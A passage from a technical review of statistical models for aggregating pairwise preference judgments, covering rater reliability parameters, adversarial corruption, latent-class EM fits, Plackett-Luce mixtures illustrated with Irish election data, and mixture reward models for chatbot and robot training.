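The correction can also show that its assumption is wrong. If 30% of answers are reversed, no item can win more than 70% of its comparisons with another, apart from chance variation. In the four-item example, where thirty of the hundred raters have scores of their own, A wins 84% of its comparisons with C. The formula turns this into an impossible win rate of 134%.

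With linked comparisons, the analyst can estimate a separate η for each rater. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced a method of this kind, Crowd-BT, for judgments by paid online workers. In their model, rater k picks i over j with probability

ηₖσ(u(i) − u(j)) + (1 − ηₖ)σ(u(j) − u(i))

A rater with ηₖ = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model. At ηₖ = 0.5, the rater is equally likely to choose either item regardless of their scores, so that rater's answers do not affect the estimated scores. At ηₖ = 0, the model reverses every answer, so the rater is as informative as one with ηₖ = 1.

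The fit alternates between finding the most likely scores with every ηₖ held fixed and finding the most likely ηₖ for each rater with the scores held fixed. Chen and colleagues also add an imaginary item that has beaten each real item once and lost to it once. Without it, an item that won all its comparisons would get an infinite score.

This procedure can produce an upside-down ranking. Changing the sign of every score and replacing every ηₖ with 1 − ηₖ leaves every probability unchanged, so the comparisons alone can't show which version is right. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with ηₖ = 1 for every rater if most raters are good. They tested this on 4,000 simulated comparisons of 100 items. When raters gave the true preference two thirds of the time on average, Crowd-BT put 87% of item pairs in the right order, compared with 80% for a plain Bradley-Terry model. When raters gave it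 only one third of the time, Crowd-BT almost completely reversed the ranking, with 11% of pairs in the right order. Setting the starting values from each rater's answers to five pairs with known answers raised this to 90%.

Chen and colleagues also collected 12,728 real judgments from 624 workers about which of two texts was harder to read. Crowd-BT's ordering matched the texts' official grade levels for 69.8% of pairs, and plain Bradley-Terry's matched for 68.2%.

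### Arbitrary corruption

A saboteur may do more damage with some other pattern than by reversing every answer. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) allows an adversary who knows the true scores to change, delete or invent the recorded win rates of some pairs. Each compared pair, with all its answers, is therefore either honest or contaminated as a whole. The paper proves that, given unlimited comparisons on each honest pair, the scores are identifiable if and only if, for every division of the items into two sets, more than half of the compared pairs with one item in each set are honest.

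The condition comes from a simple attack. To promote a set of items, the adversary adds the same amount to all their scores and changes the comparisons between those items and the rest to match. Comparisons within the set, or among the remaining items, still fit because only score differences matter. The altered data then fit a Bradley-Terry model with the wrong scores and show no sign of tampering. With four items and all six pairs compared, the scores can be recovered if one pair is corrupted, but never if two are.

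When there are many items and the pairs are chosen at random, the threshold is a quarter of each item's pairs. This is because if the items are divided into two equal halves, about half of each item's pairs straddle the division, and an adversary who corrupts half of those, a quarter of the total, produces a tie.

Agarwal and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm, but it tolerates less corruption than this. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for A over B plus those for B over C must equal those for A over C. The algorithm finds loops of pairs that violate this rule and removes enough pairs to break every such loop. When each item appears in only a few compared pairs, the share of corruption the algorithm is guaranteed to handle shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows.

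Treating pairs as the contaminated unit models bad raters poorly. In the example, thirty dissenters answer every question, so they affect all six pairs. Datar and colleagues make a similar objection, and their algorithm, Byzantine Spectral Ranking, removes raters instead. It has a group of raters compare one item with the same set of other items. For every possible assignment of plus and minus signs to these comparisons, it adds up each rater's signed answers and compares the total with the median rater's. When more raters have totals far from the median than chance would explain, it drops those raters and ranks the items from the remaining answers.

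The guarantee covers any share of malicious raters below one half, given enough raters per pair. At one half or above, no algorithm can succeed for every set of true scores. Datar and colleagues prove this by comparing two situations, each with equal numbers of honest and malicious raters. In the first, the honest raters follow one set of scores and the malicious raters follow another. In the second, the two groups swap scores. The data look the same in both, so an algorithm that recovers the honest scores in one situation recovers the malicious scores in the other. The malicious raters in this proof behave exactly like a second latent class.

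The guarantee has little practical use. Datar and colleagues calculate that, with the thresholds used in the proof, their faster version would begin to remove raters only with more than about 10²¹ items, so they chose looser thresholds for simulations with 200 items. Voting according to a fixed, randomly chosen ranking hurt the modified algorithm most of the four strategies they tried, but its error was still about half that of the standard algorithm. Reversing the true preferences did less harm, which suggests that raters who consistently follow an unrelated ranking are harder to filter out than those who vote against the true one.

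### A reliability parameter for each rater

Few raters are all-knowing adversaries. A reliability parameter β, which multiplies the score differences, describes ordinary carelessness more naturally. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lets β range from −1 to 1, so it also covers raters who tend to prefer the lower-scoring item.

β and Crowd-BT's η describe different kinds of error. If two items are 10 points apart, a rater with η = 0.9 still picks the worse one 10% of the time, like someone who sometimes presses the wrong button. A rater with β = 0.5 picks it less than 1% of the time but makes many mistakes when the items are close.

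Because β multiplies the scores, the likelihood can have several local maxima. The algorithm by Shejole and colleagues, BoRaEM, uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and updating the parameters. It attaches a hidden variable to each comparison that would make the log-likelihood quadratic in the scores if its value were known. Write d for the winner's current score minus the loser's. The algorithm then goes through these steps:

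1. For each comparison, compute x = βd and a weight κ = tanh(x/2) / (2x), or 1/4 if x is 0.
2. Hold the scores fixed and set each rater's reliability to β = Σd / (2Σκd²), summing over that rater's comparisons.
3. Hold the reliabilities fixed and solve a set of linear equations for the scores. Answers from a rater with β near zero have almost no influence here.
4. Shift the scores so that they average zero, and alternate between steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.
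5. Rescale the scores to a standard spread, adjust the reliabilities to match, and return to step 1.

The rescaling is necessary because doubling every score and halving every β changes nothing in the model.

Shejole and colleagues prove that the likelihood never falls from one round to the next, though the fit may settle on a solution that is not the best overall. A second theorem shows that each round's result is close to the best available in that round. It applies only when all scores are within 0.1 of zero, which means the best item beats the worst at most 55% of the time. It also works best when each rater's scores are a multiple of one shared list, a pattern that a second class of raters with its own scores breaks.

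The gains on real data were small. In one dataset, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgments about which of two faces was older. BoRaEM put 79.21% of pairs in the right order by true age, against 79.01% for plain Bradley-Terry. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on easy pairs, so little spam was left. On a version of the reading-difficulty data, Crowd-BT came first with 70.0%, followed by BoRaEM with 69.6% and plain Bradley-Terry with 68.0%. BoRaEM's advantage over Crowd-BT was mainly speed. It took about 7 seconds on the face data, while Crowd-BT took 138.

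Shejole and colleagues then added artificial spammers to the face data until they made up 44% of the workers. Some chose at random, some always favoured one side of the screen, and some gave inverted answers. BoRaEM and two similar methods with a β for each rater were the most robust, followed by Crowd-BT, while plain Bradley-Terry got much worse.

Allowing β to be negative makes the upside-down solution possible again. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, examine this for reward models that train simulated robots. Their method, TriTrust, starts with equal trust in every rater and a reward of zero for everything, so the first update is close to a plain Bradley-Terry fit and follows the larger group of raters. They note that following the majority does not guarantee a correct result. The fit had the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable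 raters and one adversarial one, but in none with one reliable rater and three adversarial ones.

### Reliability without item scores

Most pairs of chatbot answers appear in a dataset only once or a few times, so the analyst can't estimate a separate score for each answer. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, keep Crowd-BT's formula but take the chance that one answer is better from the policy they are training. Let p be that chance for the answer the rater preferred, and η the rater's current reliability. The chance that the recorded preference is correct is then

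w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

For a rater with η = 0.9, w is 97% when the policy gives the preferred answer an 80% chance of being better, but falls to 50% when that chance is 10% and to 32% when it is 5%.

The next step trains the policy with weight w on the recorded preference and weight 1 − w on its reverse. The rater's new reliability, η, is the average of w over all of that rater's comparisons. In practice, Cao and colleagues use small batches and move η a tenth of the way towards the average in each one. Training this way moves p towards w, which is higher than p whenever η is above one half. In the last case above, it raises p from 5% towards 32%, where ordinary training would push it towards 100%. The policy moves away from a rater's chosen answers only when that rater's η is below one half.

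They applied this to MultiPref, a preference dataset that identifies its 227 raters, and trained with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against a reference system's, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. The gains were similar with a different judge.

Such gains may have sources other than telling raters apart. Cao and colleagues also fitted a single η to all raters, using data without rater names. The adjusted win rate of Mistral-7B rose from 28.5% to 35.5%, the largest gain they report on this measure. Most of this gain depended on starting η at 0.9, since starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave a win rate of about 31%.

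On MultiPref, most fitted reliabilities were close to 1, but a tail of much lower values appeared with both models and every starting value tried. Cao and colleagues interpret the tail as noisy raters, but the estimate measures only how well a rater agrees with the policy. Their proof that it converges to the rater's true reliability assumes that the policy already matches the true preferences. They also treated GPT-4o's choices as the true preferences and added artificial errors, and the estimates closely tracked the error rate. Neither the proof nor this check included raters with consistent preferences of their own. The benchmark can't distinguish such raters from noisy ones either, because its judge applies one standard to every answer and may have the same preferences as the majority.

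Some of the labels that RE-PO down-weights are clearly bad. One prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The response labeled as better gave the number and then added a long series of invented exercises, several of them wrong. RE-PO estimated about a 4% chance that this label was correct.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes each rater in more detail, by how often they give each label, including a tie, for each true preference. These rates can distinguish a rater who calls too many ties from one who reverses preferences. However, the method then averages each rater's rates of correct labels into one reliability score, and it estimates the true preferences from the same raters' answers.

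### A minority with its own preferences

In the four-item example, the thirty dissenters rank the items B, D, A, C from best to worst, while the majority ranks them A, B, C, D. To see how these methods would treat the dissenters, we can hold the scores at the majority's values and fit a reliability to a single rater, using the answers that a rater of each kind would give on average. The second column is the sum over the 12 comparisons of the winner's majority score minus the loser's, which is the Σd in BoRaEM's formula.

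| Rater | Sum over 12 comparisons | Fitted β | Crowd-BT's η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rater | 14.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One of the thirty dissenters | −0.3 | −0.02 | 0.50 |
| Random clicker | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Rater with exactly opposed scores | −14.3 | −1.00 | 0 |

A reliability parameter measures how closely a rater's preferences match the shared scores, so it barely separates a dissenter with firm preferences from someone who never reads the items. The dissenters' scores for the four items have zero correlation with the majority's. A dissenter usually agrees with the majority on three of the six pairs and disagrees on the other three, so the agreements and disagreements nearly cancel.

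Estimating the scores jointly with β changes little, because a rater with β near zero has almost no influence on them. A's fitted score is about one point above B's, as it is for the majority. Plain Bradley-Terry, which weights all raters equally, gives A a lead of only 0.05. The reliability model is therefore better for estimating the majority's scores, but an analyst who uses it to average over the whole panel effectively leaves out 30% of the raters, who appear in the output as unreliable.

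The estimates for individuals are also rough. With only 12 answers, the typical error in β is about 0.3 for a dissenter and 0.5 for a majority rater. Some dissenters will therefore look moderately reliable and others mildly adversarial, even though they all have the same scores.

A minority with exactly opposed scores fares worse, because the model counts each of its choices as a vote for the item it rejected. This is the right correction for raters who misread the instructions and marked the worse answer. But if 30% of raters sincerely prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones, the minority's choices will push the policy towards longer answers.

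Giving up the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't solve the problem. In *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, Zhang and Chen (2025) let choice probabilities differ between raters and look for the ranking that agrees with the most comparisons. Their guarantees still require all raters to favor the same item in each pair. The dissenters break that assumption on A against B, A against D, and C against D.

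### Where one standard applies

The case for these models is strongest when a correct answer exists independently of the raters. Someone who consistently picks the younger face as the older one is wrong, however coherent their answers are, and reversing those answers improves the estimate. Known answers also remove the need to trust the majority, as in Chen and colleagues' simulation, which used five pairs with known answers. The case is also strong when there is a lot of spam. The results on the face data suggest that reliability parameters add little when the panel has been carefully screened but a great deal when it hasn't.

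No such check is possible for matters of taste. Datar and colleagues tested their algorithm on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with simulated malicious voters added. They had to use the scores that a standard algorithm fitted to everybody's rankings as the "true" scores.

Where no expert answers exist, Chen and colleagues suggest treating a pair's answer as known if more than ten raters have judged the pair and at least 90% of them agree. This still relies on the majority, but it can help the minority in the example. No pair there reaches 90% agreement, but three reach about 80% (A against C, B against C, and B against D), and both groups lean the same way on all three. A dissenter gives the agreed answer on these pairs 80% of the time, a majority rater 83% and a random clicker 50%. Six answers per rater are too few to judge individuals, but the thirty dissenters give 180 in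 total. If an analyst pooled the answers to these pairs from all the raters with β near zero, the analyst could see that they had been reading the items.

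## Fitting a latent-class model

A model with one list of scores and a reliability parameter for each rater gives the thirty dissenters in the four-item example about the same reliability as people who click at random, because it compares everyone with that list. A latent-class model estimates a second list for the dissenters. Estimating their scores requires knowing who they are, which in turn has to be worked out from the scores. This problem is usually solved with expectation-maximisation (EM), which BoRaEM uses to estimate reliabilities. In a latent-class model, the hidden quantity is each rater's class.

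### The EM algorithm

The analyst starts from a guess at each class's share wₖ and scores uₖ. If rater r belonged to class k, the likelihood of all that rater's answers would be

Lₖ(r) = the product, over r's comparisons, of σ(uₖ(winner) − uₖ(loser))

Since the class is unknown, the probability of r's answers is the sum of wₖLₖ(r) over the classes. The log-likelihood of the whole panel adds up the logarithm of that sum for every rater. A logarithm of a sum doesn't separate into one term per class, so the analyst can't simply fit each class on its own. EM makes the problem separable by repeating three steps:

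1. Compute each rater's posterior probability of belonging to each class, qₖ(r) = wₖLₖ(r) / (w₁L₁(r) + w₂L₂(r) + …).
2. Set each class's share wₖ to the average of qₖ(r) over all raters.
3. Fit a Bradley-Terry model for each class to everybody's comparisons, counting each of rater r's answers qₖ(r) times.

The third step has no closed formula, but a simple update improves the scores each time. Write sₖ(i) for e raised to the power uₖ(i). Then

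new sₖ(i) = (weighted wins of i) / (sum of qₖ(r) / (sₖ(i) + sₖ(j)) over all comparisons of i with any item j)

This update is the two-item case of one that Gormley and Murphy (2007) derive for rankings in *Exploring Voting Blocs within the Irish Electorate*. Every comparison of item i adds to the denominator, and a weak opponent adds more than a strong one, so an item doesn't get a high score just by appearing often or by beating weak opponents. No round of EM lowers the likelihood, and the analyst stops when the likelihood has almost stopped rising.

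For Plackett-Luce classes, the posterior and the shares are computed the same way, except that the probability of the rater's ranking replaces the product over comparisons. The score update treats a ranking as a series of choices from the remaining items. The numerator counts how often raters chose item i. The denominator has a term for each choice where i was still available, and each term contains the sum of the scores of all the items remaining at that choice. If a rater ranks only their top two items, the series stops after two choices.

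### Assigning one rater

Suppose the current guesses equal the true values in the example, and a rater prefers B to A, D to C and D to A. These answers have probabilities 0.27, 0.27 and 0.05 under the majority's scores, and 0.88, 0.88 and 0.73 under the minority's. The table adds one answer at a time.

| Answers so far | Likelihood under majority's scores | Likelihood under minority's scores | Posterior for the minority |
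|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.30 |
| B over A | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.58 |
| B over A, D over C | 0.072 | 0.776 | 0.82 |
| B over A, D over C, D over A | 0.0034 | 0.567 | 0.99 |

The last row comes from 0.3 × 0.567 / (0.3 × 0.567 + 0.7 × 0.0034). In the next score update, each of this rater's three answers has a weight of 0.99 for the minority's scores and 0.01 for the majority's.

After the first answer, assigning the rater to a class is little better than a coin toss. The minority is more than three times as likely as the majority to pick B over A, but it is less than half the size. A preference for B over C is even less informative because both groups tend to share it. That answer alone raises the probability that a rater belongs to the minority from 0.30 to 0.36. If the analyst had one A–B answer from each of the hundred raters and assigned each rater to the likelier class, she would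 misclassify about 22, compared with 30 if she assigned everyone to the majority.

With all 12 answers per rater, the model would put only about two of the hundred raters in the wrong group, one from each group. That figure assumes the scores are correct, but in a real fit the analyst estimates them from the same answers, so the posteriors look more certain than they should.

### Voting blocs in an Irish election

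Statisticians were fitting such models long before chatbots. *Latent Structure Models for Ranking Data* (Croon and Luijkx, 1993) extended the Bradley-Terry family to latent classes for complete and incomplete rankings. Food researchers adopted the idea to divide tasting panels into segments. *Analysis of ranked preference data using latent class models* (Vigneau et al., 1999) applied it to 56 consumers' rankings of seven extruded snacks.

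The best-known example is Gormley and Murphy's study of the 1997 Irish presidential election, in which voters could rank the five candidates in order of preference. They fitted Plackett-Luce mixtures to seven opinion polls and an exit poll of 2,498 voters, and found four blocs in the exit poll. The table gives each bloc's estimated share of voters and the chance that a member ranks each candidate first.

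| Bloc | Share | Banotti | McAleese | Nally | Roche | Scallon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

These blocs make political sense. Two consist of committed supporters of the leading candidates, the largest likes both of them, and the smallest supports Scallon, a conservative independent whose campaign had gone well. The earlier polls also fit the course of the campaign, with a single bloc at first that split up as the vote approached.

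Zhao and colleagues questioned whether these blocs are unique, because five candidates are too few for their results to guarantee it with four classes. EM could therefore return one set of blocs when the electorate consisted of another that fits exactly as well. They proved that some four-bloc mixtures have such an alternative, but they did not find one for this mixture, so their objection is a good reason to check whether the blocs are unique but doesn't show that they are wrong. The model has 19 free parameters and five candidates can be ranked in 120 ways, so there is no obvious shortage of information, but this count doesn't settle whether the blocs are unique.

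The blocs are also uncertain for reasons unrelated to exact identifiability. The fourth bloc has an estimated share of 0.14 with a standard error of 0.078, so it could plausibly be tiny or twice as large. Two polls taken one day apart by different companies produced different numbers of blocs, three and four. Gormley and Murphy attribute the change to McAleese's recovery from a controversy, but some of it could be due to sampling error or the companies' different methods.

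The number of blocs also depends on whether the model uses information about the voters. *A mixture of experts model for rank data* (2009) lets voters' characteristics influence their chance of belonging to each bloc. It found four blocs in a poll of 1,083 respondents taken a month before the election. A review, *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018), reports that the best mixture without such characteristics had three blocs for the same poll. Gormley and Murphy had found one bloc with real preferences in another poll from the same month and company, and their model treated the other 40% of respondents as ranking at random. A group that one model treats as noise can therefore become one or more blocs in another.

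### Alternatives to EM

EM needs a starting guess and does not guarantee the best fit. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, instead group the raters before fitting any model. For each rater, they compute every item's wins minus its losses. They reduce the resulting table, which has one row per rater, to its main patterns, cluster raters with similar rows, and fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to each cluster.

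In the example, these are the average counts over a rater's 12 comparisons.

| Rater | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rater | 4.3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −4.3 |
| One of the thirty dissenters | −1.5 | 4.3 | −4.3 | 1.5 |
| Random clicker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dissenters and the random clickers, who had nearly the same reliability, now have clearly different averages. Counting wins also reduces the data for each rater from one entry per pair to one per item. With a hundred items, that means a hundred net wins instead of 4,950 pairs, of which each rater will have judged only a few. Wu and colleagues prove that this keeps most of the distance between clusters while removing much of the noise, and that a few raters placed in the wrong cluster have little effect on its scores.

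When there are about as many raters as items, the number of comparisons each rater must make grows roughly with the square of the number of classes, apart from logarithmic factors. The constants in the proof are far too large for planning a study. For two classes, 1,000 raters and 1,000 items, its condition requires about 340,000 comparisons per rater. The proof also assumes that the analyst knows the number of classes and that the classes are equally large, unlike the 70–30 split in the example.

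Clustering first remains a practical choice. Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson (2025), in *Latent Preference Bandits*, note that a full latent-variable model may be unidentifiable or need a very large dataset. They clustered users of the film site MovieLens by their ratings and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each cluster. They simulated new users from these models to test a recommender that learns which cluster a user belongs to. The recommender did nearly as well with preference orderings recovered from data as with the true ones, though the gap was wider when users rated on different scales. Because the simulated users were drawn from clusters, the test can't show that real viewers fall into clusters.

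The method of moments skips assignment. The analyst picks frequencies that the model predicts, such as how often each item comes first, and looks for the shares and scores that best reproduce them. Zhao and colleagues built such an estimator for two Plackett-Luce classes and at least four items. It converges to the true values as the number of rankings grows, and in simulations it was much faster than Gormley and Murphy's algorithm, with similar accuracy. However, some moment methods need a great deal of data. Wu and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one that decomposes a three-way table of moments. The data needed per class grows with the cube of the number of items for the earlier method and in proportion to the number of items for theirs, again leaving out logarithmic factors.

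Bayesian mixtures add prior distributions for the shares and scores. *Bayesian Plackett-Luce Mixture Models for Partially Ranked Data* (Mollica and Tardella, 2015) uses a gamma prior for each item's e^u and a Dirichlet prior for the shares. These priors only add a few constants to the EM updates. For instance, a gamma prior with shape 2 adds one imaginary choice of each item to the numerator of the score update. If the priors are flat, the method reduces to maximum likelihood.

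Like the imaginary item in Crowd-BT, these choices keep scores finite, which matters most for small classes. In the last Irish poll before the vote, one bloc of 14% had a probability of putting McAleese first that rounded to 1.00.

Mollica and Tardella also sample from the posterior distribution. Their sampler repeatedly assigns every rater to a class at random according to the current probabilities, then draws new scores and shares given those assignments. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain the classes are, including the uncertainty that a single EM fit leaves out because it treats its scores as known. Neither the priors nor the sampling makes an unidentifiable mixture identifiable, so if two sets of classes fit equally well, any preference between them comes from the prior.

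### Reward heads and experts

In chatbot data, most answers appear too rarely to have scores of their own, so neural versions of the mixture replace each class's list of scores with a network that can score any answer.

*MiCRo* trains K linear "heads" on top of a fixed reward model with about three billion parameters. Each head maps the reward model's internal features to a different score. A small router network takes the user's question as input and outputs the weights for averaging the heads' Bradley-Terry probabilities. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded preferences, with a penalty that keeps the router from relying too heavily on one head.

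In a second stage, the router also takes as input a description of what the user wants, and learns from about 50 examples of each kind of request. For each example, the method multiplies each head's old weight by pₖ^(1/τ), where pₖ is the probability that head k assigned to the recorded preference, and rescales the weights to sum to one. The router then learns to predict these new weights. With τ = 1, they would be exactly EM's posterior for a single comparison. The experiments use τ = 0.001 or 0.0001, which makes the assignment almost all-or-nothing. At τ = 0.001, if two heads start with equal weights, one that assigned the preference a probability of 60% gets about 20 million times the weight of one that assigned it 59%.

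The heads learn different standards. In the RPR dataset, each preference comes with a stated criterion. One of the ten heads scored 100% on RPR's test pairs for clarity and 96% on those for factual accuracy, but only 33% on those for creativity. Another scored 90% on creativity and 28% on clarity. With the trained router, average accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 65.9% for a single reward head. The gain was smaller on HelpSteer2, which has human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. There, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 78.3%. When the models were trained on a general collection of about 700,000 preferences and tested on RPR's criteria, the router raised accuracy only from 80.0% to 81.1%.

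*MiCRo* also proves that a single Bradley-Terry model has an irreducible error when the population contains several groups. The lower bound on this error grows with the variance between the groups' choice probabilities. The proof assumes only that the model makes the same prediction whichever group a comparison came from. This is also true of a mixture whose router takes only the question as input, so the same bound applies. Adding heads removes this error only if the model also has information about which group is answering.

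In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) train reward models for simulated robots on comparisons of two short recordings of movement. Four "experts" share a network's lower layers, and each produces its own reward. A router sets the experts' weights based on the recording. The model uses these weights to average the experts' rewards, then applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the averages.

PrefMoE averages its experts' scores before converting them to a probability, so each recording ends up with one score. It is therefore a single Bradley-Terry model with a flexible reward function, however many experts it has. In the four-item example, averaging the two groups' scores with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 puts A 1.8 points above D, which predicts that A wins 86% of comparisons. A latent-class model averages the two groups' probabilities instead, which gives the true rate of 75%.

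PrefMoE still performs well. With labels from 100 annotators, robots trained on its rewards averaged 84.3 on six movement tasks, compared with 77.4 for the same model with one expert and 67.3 for a method that filters out suspicious labels. On five manipulation tasks with labels from 10 annotators, its success rate was 74.6%, only slightly above the single-expert model's 73.4%.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the gains to differences between annotators. As evidence, they varied the number of annotators while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. One expert did about as well as four with 10 annotators, but much worse with 100. However, a larger pool could also contain more careless people, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. When they flipped an extra 30% of the labels at random in another test, the four-expert model kept 88% of its score and the single expert kept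 74%. Random flips contain no groups of annotators for the experts to find, so at least part of the advantage must come from something else, such as the four experts' additional capacity.

Their account of one navigation task also conflicts with their results. They write that a single expert narrowly won in a medium-sized maze, and they take this as a sign that routing helps only where annotators disagree. But their results table shows the four-expert model ahead, 65.1 to 60.4.

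### Groups of raters or kinds of question?

Neither router takes the annotator's identity as input, so neither set of components represents rater groups in the latent-class sense. If two annotators disagree about the same pair, the router receives the same input for both and assigns the same weights.

*MiCRo* builds its training data from answers that people had rated on several attributes, and turns each attribute into its own set of comparisons. The answer rated higher for correctness might lose to the other on verbosity, and both results go into the data. The heads recover these criteria, which one rater could apply on different occasions. The second stage could receive information about the user, such as demographics or past conversations, but the experiments give it only descriptions of the criteria.

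The components' average weights also don't estimate class shares, because both training methods push the router towards using the components equally. PrefMoE does this because one expert otherwise took over within 1,000 passes through the data. If 5% of raters had a distinct preference, this pressure would push the router away from giving them a component with a 5% weight.

A head for each criterion may be what the analyst needs for a policy that has to serve different requests. To find out whether thirty raters have a different view, however, the analyst has to group each rater's answers together again. The simplest way is to multiply the probabilities of all of one rater's comparisons within each head before computing a posterior, as in ordinary EM. Chidambaram and colleagues' EM-DPO does this with policies in place of reward heads. If the dataset includes rater names, the analyst can also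 use them to check heads trained without them. If two raters judge similar questions but different heads consistently fit their answers best, the heads capture something about the raters.

A model that does link answers can lead to the opposite mistake. If programmers mostly rate answers about code and everyone else mostly rates poetry, a latent-class fit may find two groups of raters who differ only in the questions they saw. Giving every rater some of the same questions would distinguish this from a real difference in how raters judge answers.

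### How a fit can mislead

EM only improves on its starting point, so it can stop at a local optimum, a fit that small changes can't improve even though a different set of classes would have a higher likelihood. In the extreme case, both classes start with the same scores, so every rater's posterior equals the class shares. Both classes then receive the same weighted data and the same update, so they remain identical, and the algorithm returns a single Bradley-Terry model under two labels. Analysts usually run EM from many random starts and keep the fit with the highest likelihood.

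Choosing a good starting point for EM can help more than adding random restarts. *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2023) turns rankings into pairwise comparisons, clusters the raters, and starts EM from the clusters. It proves an error bound for this starting point when the classes have equal shares. The clustering also works for a wider family of ranking models, but it needs the differences between classes to be large compared with the noise in individual rankings, so a minority whose preferences are only slightly unusual is still easy to miss.

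Label switching is a smaller problem. Renumbering the classes leaves the likelihood unchanged, so with EM the analyst only has to match up the classes before comparing two runs. In Bayesian sampling, the labels can swap during a run. If they swapped halfway through a run on the example, the average scores for both classes would be A 0.5, B 1.0, C −1.0 and D −0.5, which match nobody's preferences in the panel. Mollica and Tardella relabel the draws before averaging them.

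A rater can be confidently assigned to a class without resembling it. The posterior only compares the classes in the model with one another, and its probabilities sum to one even when no class fits the rater. Suppose a random clicker gives 12 answers and the analyst applies the two-class model with its true scores. About 60% of the time, the clicker gets a posterior of at least 0.9 for one of the classes. The clicker's answers are unlikely under both classes, but the analyst can see this only from the likelihoods, not from the posterior.

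Extra classes can also make up for errors in the formula each class uses. Suppose all raters share one list of scores, but half follow it closely and half are careless. A two-class fit would produce one class with widely spaced scores and another with nearly the same order but smaller gaps. The improvement in fit alone would suggest that the panel holds two opinions. If one class's scores are roughly a multiple of the other's, a reliability parameter is a simpler explanation.

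The Irish data show this ambiguity. The Plackett-Luce model assumes that voters choose their third candidate as carefully as their first. Gormley and Murphy also fitted a version by Benter, which multiplies the score differences at each position by a "dampening" number between 0 and 1. When they treated the exit-poll voters as one group, the number was 0.73 for second choices, 0.18 for third choices and 0 for fourth choices, meaning that fourth choices were random. Once they allowed several blocs, adding dampening barely improved the fit after the penalty for extra parameters. The four blocs may therefore partly reflect a single electorate whose voters pay little attention after their second choice.

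Leaving out real classes can distort the other part of the model just as badly. Gormley and Murphy also analysed 29,988 ballots from the Dublin West constituency in 2002. With a single class, the dampening number was 0.94 for both the sixth and the seventh choice, as if voters had made them almost as carefully as their first. With fifteen blocs, the numbers fell to 0.41 and 0.28. Two of the blocs gave nearly all their support to Fianna Fáil and differed mainly in whom they preferred once its two candidates were no longer available. One of the two strongly favoured the Progressive Democrats, Fianna Fáil's coalition partner. A class with such a specific and sensible pattern is harder to explain as a failure of the formula than one that is merely less decisive than the rest.

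## Adding a noise class to the latent classes

A panel can include both a minority with its own preferences and people who click without reading. Neither kind of model fitted so far can represent both groups. A latent-class model has to assign the random clickers to some preference class, and a reliability parameter barely separates them from the minority. Adding a noise class to the preference classes allows a single model to represent both groups.

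### A class with no scores to estimate

Suppose rater r makes n comparisons, and Lₖ(r) is the likelihood of all of them under the scores of class k. With K preference classes and a noise class of share w₀, the probability of r's answers is

w₀ × (1/2)ⁿ + w₁L₁(r) + … + w_K L_K(r)

where the K + 1 shares sum to one. The noise class is a Bradley-Terry class whose scores are all equal, so it adds only one parameter, its share. EM computes its posterior as for any other class but never updates its scores. If raters rank m items, 1/m! replaces (1/2)ⁿ.

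In mixtures for rankings, this idea goes back at least to *Mixtures of distance-based models for ranking data* (Murphy and Martin, 2003), which reserved one component for "noise" rankings. The other components were Mallows models, in which a concentration parameter sets how closely rankings gather around a central one. Setting that parameter to zero makes every ranking equally likely. Crispino, Mollica and colleagues (2022) note in *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance* that Murphy and Martin's EM algorithm worked with any distance measure but was applied only to full rankings of five items. Gormley and Murphy later took the same approach with their Irish poll, in which 40% of respondents appeared to rank at random.

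### The same rater with a third explanation

The rater in the earlier example preferred B to A, D to C and D to A. With only two classes, these answers gave a posterior probability of 0.99 that the rater was in the minority class. The table below adds a noise class, with shares of 0.63 for the majority, 0.27 for the minority and 0.10 for noise. It covers those three answers and nine more from the same rater, all of which fit the minority's ranking of B, D, A, C.

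| Answers so far | Majority | Minority | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.630 | 0.270 | 0.100 |
| B over A | 0.371 | 0.520 | 0.109 |
| Also D over C | 0.163 | 0.748 | 0.089 |
| Also D over A | 0.013 | 0.913 | 0.074 |
| Also B over C, B over D and A over C | 0.015 | 0.966 | 0.019 |
| The same six answers again | 0.000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

After three answers the majority is almost ruled out, but noise still has a posterior of 0.07, because a random clicker gives any particular set of three answers one time in eight. The next three answers concern pairs on which both groups lean the same way. They cut the posterior for noise to a quarter of its previous value, though they don't help separate the minority from the majority. An analyst who chooses pairs only for how well they separate the two groups would lose some of the best evidence about which raters are reading and which are clicking at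 random.

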